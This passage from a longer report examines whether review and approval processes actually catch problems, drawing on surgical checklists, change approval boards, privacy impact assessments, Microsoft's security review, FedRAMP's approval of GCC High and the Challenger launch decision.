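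Another possibility is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of dying fell by almost 30 percent, suggests that the checklist may reveal hospitals that have not yet reached high standards. The eight-hospital study offers some support for this explanation. Death rates fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the sites in poorer countries and from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at the richer sites, where the fall could be chance. But complications at the richer sites also fell, from 10.3 to 7.1 percent, which is very unlikely to be chance. Results from Scotland also weaken the explanation. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, included in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, found a 36.6 percent relative fall in surgical deaths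 there, with no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery.

The original result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It rests on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, and there were no comparison hospitals to show what would have happened without it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

The rollout looks like the best single explanation, because large improvements came from places that put sustained work into using the checklist. That also makes it hard to credit the checklist alone, because Scotland introduced it as part of a national safety programme, and hospitals that train their staff and study their own failures may get better at surgery in other ways. An organisation that copies the checklist without that work has little reason to expect the results the eight hospitals got.

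### Do approval boards work?

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software. In its 2019 report, DORA found that organisations requiring approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team were worse at delivering software. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

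DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong. Board members may also be too far from a change to understand its effects. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests to catch bad changes early. It would keep the board for coordinating teams and weighing business risk against speed.

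The finding comes from a survey in which software workers describe their own organisation's practices and results, and someone who resents the approval process may well describe both more negatively. The survey also can't establish causation, and DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding heavier approvals. If unstable organisations are the ones that set up boards, a board could prevent many failures and the survey would still show no benefit, because the organisation's record would be no better than others'.

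*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million changes that 23 financial firms made to their systems in 2019. Of the nearly 68,000 that firms classed as major, 3.8 percent caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. Approval boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA concluded that this "raises questions" about how effective the boards are.

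Incident rates are weak evidence of how well approval boards work. Firms class a change as major because it is risky, so major changes would probably fail more often even if the boards were excellent. Firms in the FCA's data made more than 33,000 emergency changes, often with shortened checks, and only 1.5 percent caused a new incident. That low rate is poor evidence that less review makes changes safer. One explanation the FCA offers is that staff were often already dealing with an incident when they made an emergency change, so a failure did not count as a new one.

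An approval rate alone proves little, and adding the incident rate doesn't help much. Here are three invented boards that each review 1,000 major changes and never stop a sound one:

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes proposed | 38 | 74 | 125 |
| Bad changes stopped | 0 | 37 | 90 |
| Changes approved | 1,000 | 963 | 910 |
| Approved changes that cause incidents | 38 | 37 | 35 |
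| Incident rate | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 50% | 72% |

All three boards fit the FCA's overall figures, even though Board A is useless and Board C prevents nearly three quarters of the incidents that would otherwise happen.

The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. An average firm in the sample made about 3,000 major changes, which caused over 100 incidents. A board with that workload and no rejections blocked none of the changes that went wrong. It may have got other changes fixed before it voted, or spaced them out so that they did not clash. The FCA suggests that many boards are closer to "flight control" than to assurance. That can be useful, but nobody should treat such a board's approval as evidence that a change is safe.

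The same study also found evidence for formal oversight. Firms whose arrangements for governing technology changes had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. But these arrangements cover much more than the board, and it is again unclear what caused the difference. Many firms reviewed their arrangements after studying what had gone wrong, so newer arrangements may be a sign of recent failures.

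A firm could test whether its board prevents incidents by sending a random half of its less dangerous major changes to the board, giving the other half only a review by colleagues, and counting the incidents in each group. It would need about 1,200 changes in each group to detect a halving of a 3.8 percent incident rate. A firm of average size in the FCA's sample makes enough major changes to finish within a year or so.

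### What helps reviewers find defects

Reviewers who know the work seem to find deeper problems, and DORA criticizes boards largely because their members don't know it. But the people who know a product best usually built it or work beside those who did. Fagan dealt with this by filling the team with people who understood the software and having an outsider run the inspection. Financial firms similarly told the FCA that they wanted a range of experts on boards to examine each change from both the technical and the business side.

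Reviewers can know what they are approving when changes are small. At 150 lines an hour, one of Fagan's two-hour sessions covers 300 lines. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, a single coding task could reach 5,000 lines, which would take more than 33 hours at that pace. Most of the review meetings they watched lasted 30 to 90 minutes. The reviewers had read the code beforehand, but it is hard to believe that anyone had read 5,000 lines at Fagan's speed.

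The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. These firms tended to have more automation and less outdated technology, which may explain part of the difference. Firms that did more of their development using DevOps, which joins development and operations and often speeds up releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Some changes can't be split into smaller releases. Firms gave the example of new regulations, which may require many changes by a fixed date.

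Specific questions help because, as Fagan observed, people have to be taught or prompted to find errors. A long list is not enough. The company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had a 90-item checklist, but reviewers hardly used it and some employees did not know it existed. Google's rule that a past disaster should justify each question kept its list tied to things that had gone wrong and gave teams a reason to take it seriously.

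Launch checklist questions work best for failures that have happened before, and they let even a reviewer who has never seen the product catch them. The checklist won't contain the right question for a failure nobody has seen yet, so a reviewer has to understand the product well enough to think of the question.

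## When privacy assessments change a product

A privacy impact assessment is meant to find problems before anyone has built the system or collected the data. Checking that an organisation has written an assessment report is much easier than checking whether the assessment changed the product.

### How an assessment works

Methods vary, but an assessment under EU law generally has seven steps. Suppose a bus company wants an app that records passengers' journeys and offers them discounts.

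1. Screening: the company decides whether the project is risky enough to need a full assessment. An app that tracks the movements of thousands of people almost certainly is.
2. Mapping data flows: the team sets out what the app collects, where the data goes, who can see it and when the company deletes it. The map has to include outside suppliers, such as the firm that hosts the database.
3. Finding risks: some risks exist even if the app works perfectly, because a journey history can reveal that someone visits a cancer clinic every week. Others come from leaks, errors or abuse, such as an employee looking up an ex-partner. The team rates the likelihood and severity of each risk.
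4. Choosing measures: the company could keep journeys for a week instead of five years, or have the phone count trips without ever sending locations to the company. The team then rates the risks again, and whatever is left is the residual risk.
5. Consultation: the team asks the company's data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and monitors compliance, and perhaps some passengers. If the residual risk is still high, the company must also consult the regulator.
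6. Sign-off: a senior person approves the project, rejects it or sets conditions.
7. Revision: the team reopens the assessment when the app or its risks change.

If a privacy assessment changes the product, it is usually when the team chooses measures to reduce privacy risks. Counting trips on the phone instead of storing them in a central database, for example, changes the design, and is easy to adopt only if nobody has built the database yet.

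### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required privacy assessments since May 2018. Before that, organisations had to notify regulators of most data processing in advance. Rijo's *DPIA* (2026) describes the change as a move from asking permission to "self-assessed accountability".

Article 35 requires an assessment in three situations: automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. In other cases the organisation judges whether the risk is likely to be high. EU regulators have published nine criteria to help, including data about children or employees, combined datasets and new technology. A project that meets two of them will usually need an assessment.

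The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether that processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals and set out the safeguards. The organisation must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected "where appropriate". It must review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

If the residual risk is high, Article 36 gives the regulator eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to respond with written advice before the project starts. Skipping a required assessment or consultation can lead to a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

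So the organisation makes both judgements that determine how much scrutiny it gets. Say the bus company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and counts 9 or more as high. A leak with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4 scores 12, so the company has to consult the regulator and wait up to 14 weeks. If the team decides that a planned security measure will cut the likelihood to 2, the score falls to 8 and the company can launch without consulting the regulator. A team with a launch date can reach the lower score without lying, just by being a little optimistic about the likelihood.

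Regulators can punish poor assessments. Rijo notes that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35. But if the product is already in use when the regulator acts, a fine is a weak substitute for a review that can block the launch.

### The 2026 template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a standard assessment form for consultation in April 2026. Organisations do not have to use it. Regulators plan to adopt the final version as their only template or align their own templates with it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

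Much of the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) restates the law, but a few of its fields could make it harder to treat the assessment as a ritual. In these fields, organisations record what they left out of the assessment and why, what the data protection officer advised, and what they did about that advice. If they did not consult the people affected, they also explain why.

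Teams also mark each safeguard on the form as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) defines "implemented" as running in the live system, with evidence that the safeguard works. The distinction matters because the form lets teams count planned safeguards when they first rate the risks, so a low rating can depend on a safeguard that nobody has built.

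Another table lists only the additional measures, those not in the original plan. This is probably the most useful part of the form for judging whether assessments have any effect. If the table is empty in project after project, either the designs were excellent from the start or the assessments are changing nothing. A team could cheat by leaving an obvious safeguard out of its first plan and then "adding" it, so a dated copy of the original design should accompany the form.

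At the end, a responsible official chooses one of four decisions: abandon the project, consult the regulator, approve the project, or approve it once specified conditions are met. It helps that the form lists rejection, but it doesn't require the official to give reasons for the decision.

One response to the consultation, *The Illusion of Assurance*, criticizes the requirement that teams only discuss whether a safeguard is effective, without measuring it. A mathematically proven limit on what a dataset can reveal about any one person may therefore look no better on paper than crude masking. This criticism is reasonable for large datasets, but it applies less to decisions like whether to collect locations at all, which often matter most.

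### What the studies measured

Researchers have learned a fair amount about how organisations carry out privacy assessments and very little about what happens to the products.

The broadest review is *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024). They searched four research databases, screened 746 records and included 45 studies of assessments in practice. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews. Only four used quantitative methods, all of them surveys, and most of those relied on convenience samples. A survey cannot show what a product would have been like without the assessment, so even the quantitative studies leave open whether assessments change products.

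The studies describe both good and bad assessments in detail. Some practitioners said that assessments made developers justify the data they collected and raised problems while changes were still cheap. Others described assessments that staff completed as standard practice and then "put on a shelf". Some organisations assessed the risks to themselves instead of the risks to their customers. One consultant described tension with clients who wanted the final wording of reports to mask the main problems so that critics could not use the text against them. Iwaya and colleagues count how many studies mention each problem, but those counts do not show how common the problem is in organisations.

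They also found disagreement over whether the methods work at all. Some of the studies they reviewed point to the limited evidence that assessments achieve their goals at a reasonable cost. Hardly anyone has run a study that could test this, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that assessments fail.

More recent figures come from Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, who surveyed people involved in assessments at European organisations in March 2025. They received 29 usable responses, largely through professional networks and LinkedIn, so the respondents probably care more about privacy than most. Even in this group:

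- 25 used a checklist to help decide whether a project needed a full assessment.
- 13 had assessment teams of only two to four people.
- Five included a representative of the people whose data was at stake.
- 17 reviewed an assessment when the process changed, which leaves 12 that did not report doing so.
- Two made their results public.

Seventeen respondents rated the quality of their results "good" or "very good", 11 rated it "acceptable" and one rated it "poor". These respondents were rating their own work, and the software inspectors in the capture-recapture studies were also satisfied with estimates they could not check. Hansen and colleagues did not measure whether any assessment changed a product or prevented harm. The most common complaints were that the data processing was too complex (23 respondents) and that there was too little time (17).

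For *Privacy impact assessment and risk management*, a report for the UK's privacy regulator, Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues (2013) collected every British assessment they could find online. Of the 26 they found, 24 came from the public sector. Almost all showed that the assessment took place before the project was final, when it could still have influenced the design. The study doesn't show whether the assessments changed anything, because it compared them with the regulator's guidance, not with the systems that the organisations went on to build. Organisations are also more likely to publish assessments they are proud of.

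Some of the reports included promises of updates if the project changed. Wright's team found only one update online, though others may exist unpublished. Wadhwa's *Privacy impact assessment reports* (2012), an earlier comparison of reports from five countries, ended by calling for a central repository of assessments and for case studies of how closely assessors follow official methods. Because so few reports are public, outsiders can't tell how many assessments take place or which ones worked.

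### Two agencies with the same legal duty

The most informative evidence is a comparison of two US government departments that wanted to use the same technology under the same law. It covers only two programmes but follows each from assessment to design.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess privacy before they develop or buy information systems that hold personal data. White House guidance also requires the assessment to identify the threats, discuss alternatives, explain the final choice and state which choices the agency made because of the assessment. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examines how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled this duty when each proposed putting radio chips in travel documents. A suitable device can read these chips without the owner noticing.

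The State Department wanted every new US passport to have a radio chip containing the holder's photograph and the details printed on the data page. Its published privacy assessment was about a page and a half long and didn't mention radio chips, identify any privacy risks or consider any alternatives. In its proposed rule, published in February 2005, the department rejected encryption because the chip would contain only what anyone could already read in the passport. But a stranger could read the chip through your pocket without you handing over the passport, and could use it to pick out Americans in a crowd.

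Internal documents later released through a freedom of information request show that department staff were discussing secret reading of the chips as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests of the risk until February 2005, several months after it completed the assessment.

After public criticism, the department added shielding to the passport cover, a code that locks unauthorised readers out of the chip, and encryption of the signal. The rollout started a year late. The assessment had nothing to do with these improvements. By then the department had already chosen a radio chip, and Bamberger and Mulligan note that it never considered whether that was the right technology.

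Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country by land. Its two privacy assessments for the visitor programme, eight and 33 pages long, described the system's structure, how data moved through it and who had access, and listed each threat with a measure to reduce it. The chip would hold only a number linked to a record in a government database, and no personal information, so anyone who secretly read it would learn little more than the number.

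The department's chief privacy officer also met with privacy and immigration groups to hear their concerns, and later assessments and the final design reflected points they raised. Critics still had complaints, including a senator who said the department should have completed its assessment before buying the technology.

Homeland Security abandoned the chips in February 2007. Tests had found them unreliable, and a chip could not show that the person leaving with a form was the person who had received it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments contributed greatly to the scrutiny that ended the project. That is plausible, but the failed tests alone might have ended it.

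The law was the same, so the legal duty can't explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan give much of the credit to expert staff inside Homeland Security who understood both privacy and the technology. The privacy officer there also had status, since Congress had created the post and the officer could call meetings and ask for changes. At the White House budget office, by contrast, a policy analyst with little power to challenge anyone oversaw every agency's assessments.

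Outside pressure also mattered. Homeland Security had a privacy advisory committee, and advocacy groups followed the visitor programme closely. Bamberger and Mulligan searched ten years of congressional records and found only two hearings with sustained discussion of privacy assessments, and Homeland Security's privacy officers testified at both.

Bamberger and Mulligan see a precedent in environmental law. Since 1970 US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements, and many resisted at first. Agencies began to take the statements seriously after a White House council issued detailed rules and courts started halting projects whose statements were inadequate. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had yet challenged a privacy assessment in court.

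This comparison calls for caution, partly because the two programmes were chosen for their sharp differences. The State Department was also working to an international passport standard, which may have left it less freedom. Homeland Security's former privacy officer was one of the people interviewed, and Mulligan was herself seeking passport documents from the government. Still, the contrast seems to have extended beyond these programmes. The advocacy group CDT (2008) told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while Homeland Security's were 25 to 35.

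Official statistics gave the opposite impression, with the State Department far ahead of Homeland Security in completed assessments. State reported complete assessments for 151 percent of the systems that needed one, an impossible figure that came from a difference in terminology. Homeland Security had no adequate assessment for 76 percent of its systems. That is also a serious failing, because good assessments of some systems do nothing for the rest.

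### Meta's move to automated decisions

Most of these assessments concern a few large projects. Meta changes its products constantly, and a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission requires it to review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before release and document its decisions.

For years, people did nearly all of this work. Reviewers considered whether a change might violate users' privacy, harm children or help misleading content spread, and a team generally could not launch the change without their approval.

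In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but people would still review some projects, such as those that posed new kinds of risk or where the team asked for help.

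One former Meta executive told NPR that they expected more products to launch faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, so Meta would prevent fewer problems before they reached the public. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. In his experience, self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

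Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues. But the internal documents show that the company was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Those areas don't all seem low-risk, although a minor change within any of them could be.

There is a good case for some automation, because a reviewer who spends the day approving changes to button colours has less time for a new feature that tracks location. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told NPR that people can review only so much in the time available, though she also thought automated systems needed human checks.

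In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation responsible for these reviews. Press reports quoted an internal memo in which the executive in charge, Michel Protti, said that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. That may be true, as software applies rules more consistently than tired people do. But consistent rules can still miss a type of risk, and they will then miss it in every product. To support the claim, Meta would need to have experts assess a sample of projects without seeing the automated decisions, and report how often they found a serious risk that the system had missed.

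### Whether the design can still change

The passport case shows what happens when an assessment comes too late or ignores what staff already know. Practitioners in the studies that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed also say that an assessment can achieve very little once an organisation has fixed the design and spent most of the money. Public comments can also come too late. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that outsiders who see a proposal only when it is well developed tend to get small revisions rather than a different technology.

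An organisation should require the assessment before any commitment that is hard to reverse, such as signing a contract or starting to build a database. A fixed date is less useful because project schedules slip, and the contract may be signed before the assessment is done. The assessment should also include at least one alternative that collects less data. Without one, the team can only discuss how to protect the data it has already decided to collect.

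Much of the product doesn't exist yet at the time of an early assessment, so the team is assessing intentions. It may later drop a safeguard or add a data flow that nobody expected. One assessment is therefore not enough. Reviewers can question the basic design early on, but shortly before launch somebody needs to check that the finished product matches the description and that the promised safeguards work. Organisations seem to neglect this later check, judging by the missing updates in Britain and the 12 respondents in the European survey who did not report a review after a process changed.

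Meta's questionnaire could improve the timing of reviews. If a team can get an answer in minutes, it can check an idea before writing any code, whereas a team facing a three-week wait may put off the review until the product is finished. A team might also compare two designs and pick the one with fewer requirements. But it might learn which answers produce fewer requirements and describe the same design differently.

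### Who decides that a project is low-risk

Screening may be the most important decision in the process, because a project that passes as low-risk gets no further review. It is also the decision organisations most often leave to a checklist and the people who want to launch. Privacy experts should write the screening rules, but the result still depends on the facts the product team supplies.

Review questions are safer when someone can check the answers. Google decided which launches got its short checklist partly by how much traffic they would add, which an engineer can estimate and somebody else can verify later. "Could this feature harm teenagers?" requires a forecast, and the person answering may lack the knowledge to make one and have little reason to look for bad news. It would be better to ask whether people under 18 can use the feature, whether strangers can contact them through it,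 and which stored data it reads. Software could often take the answers directly from the product's code and settings. If nobody knows an answer, the project should go to a human reviewer.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A single new default can expose millions of people's data, and AI developers have released small model updates that proved harmful. A feature that is harmless alone may also be risky when combined with one that another team is building, and neither team's questionnaire would reveal this.

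Audits help only if they are large enough and check the right projects. Imagine that a company automates 9,000 decisions a year and that 1 percent of them, or 90, miss a high-risk project. An audit of 180 randomly chosen decisions would catch about two of these mistakes on average, with a 16 percent chance of catching none. Even if the audit found no mistakes, the company could not rule out around 150 of them among the year's decisions. It could get more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the projects that would do the most damage if the screening were wrong, such as those involving children or location data, while keeping some random checks everywhere else.

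The auditor also has to look at the product. If a team forgets to mention that its feature shares data with an advertiser, the team's answers will look fine and the automated decision will follow correctly from them. The US surveillance court had the same problem when it approved applications without seeing the files behind them.

The timing of the check also matters. If the company audits decisions months after launch, it can improve the questionnaire, but users have already been exposed to whatever the screening missed. If it instead sends a random share of supposedly low-risk projects to full human review before launch, it can stop any that prove dangerous. It also gets an estimate of how often its screening is wrong, and every team has a reason to answer carefully because no team knows whether its project will be picked. This delays some projects, most of them harmless. But for a company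 that has just removed human review from up to 90 percent of its decisions, restoring it for one or two percent of them seems manageable.

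## Security sign-offs and the power to refuse

A review that picks the right projects and looks at them early enough can still fail if somebody overturns the reviewers' refusal or the reviewers back down. Security reviewers often have a formal right to refuse, so their experience is useful for understanding when a refusal lasts.

### Microsoft's final security review

In 2004, Microsoft created its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for every stage of building software. At the time, according to Microsoft, its products came out every two to three years and went through a final security review.

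Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a guide from 2012, describes the review. A security team assigned to the project carries it out with help from the developers. It takes anywhere from a few days to six weeks, and Microsoft tells teams to start it four to six weeks before release, so that they have time to fix what the reviewers find. It can't begin until the developers have finished their earlier security work. The reviewers then:

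- check the threat models, which are analyses of how someone might attack the product, to see whether the team has dealt with every known threat
- look again at security problems that the team postponed or dismissed
- validate the results of the automated security tools, and sometimes ask for more tools
- rule on requests for exceptions, where a team says it cannot meet a requirement.

The product passes if the team fixes everything. It passes "with exceptions" if the team and its security advisor agree on a compromise. They then log the remaining problems, which the team is supposed to fix in the next release. If they can't agree, the advisor can't approve the product and the team can't release it, but the team can appeal to higher management. If the team appeals, it and the advisor write a joint report on the risk and the reasons for wanting to ship anyway. The report usually goes to the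 head of the business unit and the executive responsible for company-wide security and privacy.

So only someone senior who has been told of the risk in writing can overrule the advisor. If nobody acts, the product stays at its current stage.

The exceptions are harder to assess. Microsoft says that no release can pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity, but it also lets teams pass with unresolved security issues. These may be missed requirements that nobody has shown to be exploitable. Either way, a lot depends on how the advisor classifies a problem. "The next release" was also a generous deadline for fixing these issues when releases were two or three years apart.

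The process has since changed for Microsoft's online services. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, a central tool creates a task for each requirement. A security manager and a privacy manager verify that the team has completed each task. Microsoft then releases the software to larger and larger groups, beginning with the development team.

Microsoft claims that the lifecycle as a whole produces software with "fewer and less severe vulnerabilities" at a lower development cost. Even a large, well-measured fall in vulnerabilities wouldn't show how much the final review contributed, because developers model threats and scan their code long before that review starts.

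Many flaws get through. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a story republished on *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile* (Dudley, 2026). These counts are a good reason not to treat a passed review as evidence that few serious flaws remain. They don't show what share of flaws reviews catch, however, and the model can find flaws that people with older tools would have missed.

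### How the US government approves cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services that US agencies want to use. The Obama administration set it up in 2011 so that every agency could rely on a single review of each service. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services separately.

A cloud company first hires an outside firm to assess its service, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. FedRAMP's own team then reviews the assessment and decides whether to authorise the service. That team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed services themselves against FedRAMP's standards, started using them, and only then sent them to FedRAMP for review.

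### Five years of questions about GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office services, including email, for sensitive government data. In March 2026 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High's approval that drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP received the application that April. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypts data as it moves between servers. Microsoft said that doing this for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't specify where the data is encrypted and decrypted along the way. The reviewers supplied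 a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail they wanted. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

Microsoft blames the request. John Bergin, its main contact with the programme, said there was no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. The company also says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. Microsoft may be partly right, since a vague request is hard to satisfy. But two people who had helped build such services said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. If so, a clearer template would not have helped much.

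In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper version of the government service that FedRAMP had authorised. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, came away from a call with the White House believing it would support him in standing firm. That October, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

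The refusal lasted less than a year. In December 2023 Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High at the Justice Department, criticised FedRAMP's work at a meeting with FedRAMP and Bergin. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. By the following summer GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing, and Pentagon officials were calling to ask about the stalemate.

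A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which put the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High, and concluded that approval with conditions was "better value". FedRAMP authorised the product on 26 December 2024. In an attached report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to examine the evidence carefully themselves.

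Microsoft says that it never received the team's critical findings and that it has met the conditions. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said that the programme has since strengthened its oversight. It also said that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. That role is narrower than the one set out in a 2024 White House memo, which called for FedRAMP to be able to validate companies' security claims. It is an odd defence of this decision, because the reviewers' main complaint was that they didn't have enough information.

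Much of the story comes from former reviewers who lost the argument, although internal documents support the main points. ProPublica does not report any break-in to GCC High, so it isn't clear that the review let through a serious defect. But Justice Department officials later learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help service the department's systems, despite a department rule against non-citizens doing such work without a waiver. The written security plan had not mentioned these engineers. Microsoft says it told department officials about this before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

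The final approval was close to a rubber stamp, even though the reviewers worked hard and recorded their views. They approved GCC High because agencies used it so widely, and no security finding could have changed that.

### Formal and practical power

FedRAMP could formally refuse GCC High at any time, but in practice it was much less able to make a refusal last by 2024 than in 2020.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a serious breach would cost each agency $100 million. If an agency has not yet adopted the product, a refusal costs it $1 million in delay, so refusing makes sense if it would avert more than a 1 percent chance of a breach. Once the agency has moved its data, leaving costs $20 million, so refusing makes sense only if it would avert more than a 20 percent chance. These thresholds are the same for any number of agencies, because the total cost of a breach and the total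 cost of refusing both grow in proportion to that number.

One of the original FedRAMP reviewers told the Justice Department that the team couldn't "even quantify the unknowns". That is a good reason to suspect a risk above 1 percent, but it makes an estimate of 20 percent very hard to justify.

The later reviewers were not irrational, because leaving the product had real costs. The mistake was to let agencies adopt it before anyone had answered the questions. Low prices can speed up this kind of adoption. In an April 2026 follow-up, ProPublica described how a "free" security upgrade from Microsoft had left agencies with little choice but to pay later, and compared it with current offers of AI tools to agencies for a dollar or less. After a Microsoft outage that November, a former White House official argued in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026)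 that dependence on a single vendor had left the government vulnerable.

An announced release date has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Once the date is public, customers notice a delay, and whoever asked for it has to explain it. AI developers have sometimes set launch dates before their safety tests were finished.

Missing evidence can also work in the applicant's favour. While FedRAMP waited for diagrams, agencies could keep adopting GCC High, so Microsoft lost little by answering slowly, and the delay made refusal harder. A deadline would reverse this if missing it meant the application failed, and if no new customers could adopt the product while the answer was outstanding. Delays caused by the reviewers should not count towards the deadline, otherwise the applicant would be penalised for the reviewers' backlog.

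FedRAMP now has a faster process called 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete it at a level close to the old "moderate" one. A faster decision gives a product less time to spread before it is reviewed. But FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees when ProPublica investigated, and people who had worked there said it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

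### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

In 2009 NASA's engineers could keep Discovery on the ground by saying they didn't understand the risk well enough, whereas the engineers who wanted to stop the Challenger launch in 1986 had to prove it was unsafe.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch of Challenger. Temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints against hot gas, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. The worst leakage had occurred on the coldest earlier launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

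George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company had very close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

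Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was never available. Five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues that nobody can prove a launch is certain to fail, so the lack of such proof is not evidence that the launch is safe. He places the burden of proof always on those who want to change the status quo, in this case the people who wanted to launch.

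Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo is right for a shuttle on the pad, but it gives the wrong answer for a product like GCC High. Once agencies are using it, the status quo is continued use, so the burden would fall on anyone who wanted to withdraw it. It seems better to put the burden on whoever wants to expose other people to the risk, however long the exposure has lasted. The expense and disruption of withdrawal can still count in the decision, but they aren't evidence that the product is secure.

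### How the damage came to seem normal

NASA had seen damaged O-rings for years. In July 1985, after finding that a main seal had failed on one flight, the agency placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The top shuttle managers told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

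The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the original records and came to a less damning view of the managers. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) explains that the critical decision was the first one, when engineers who had expected no damage to the rings found some, analysed it and judged it acceptable. That judgement became the baseline for the next flight, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, but because the erosion matched their predictions, the people responsible took it as a sign that they understood the joint. They also believed that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

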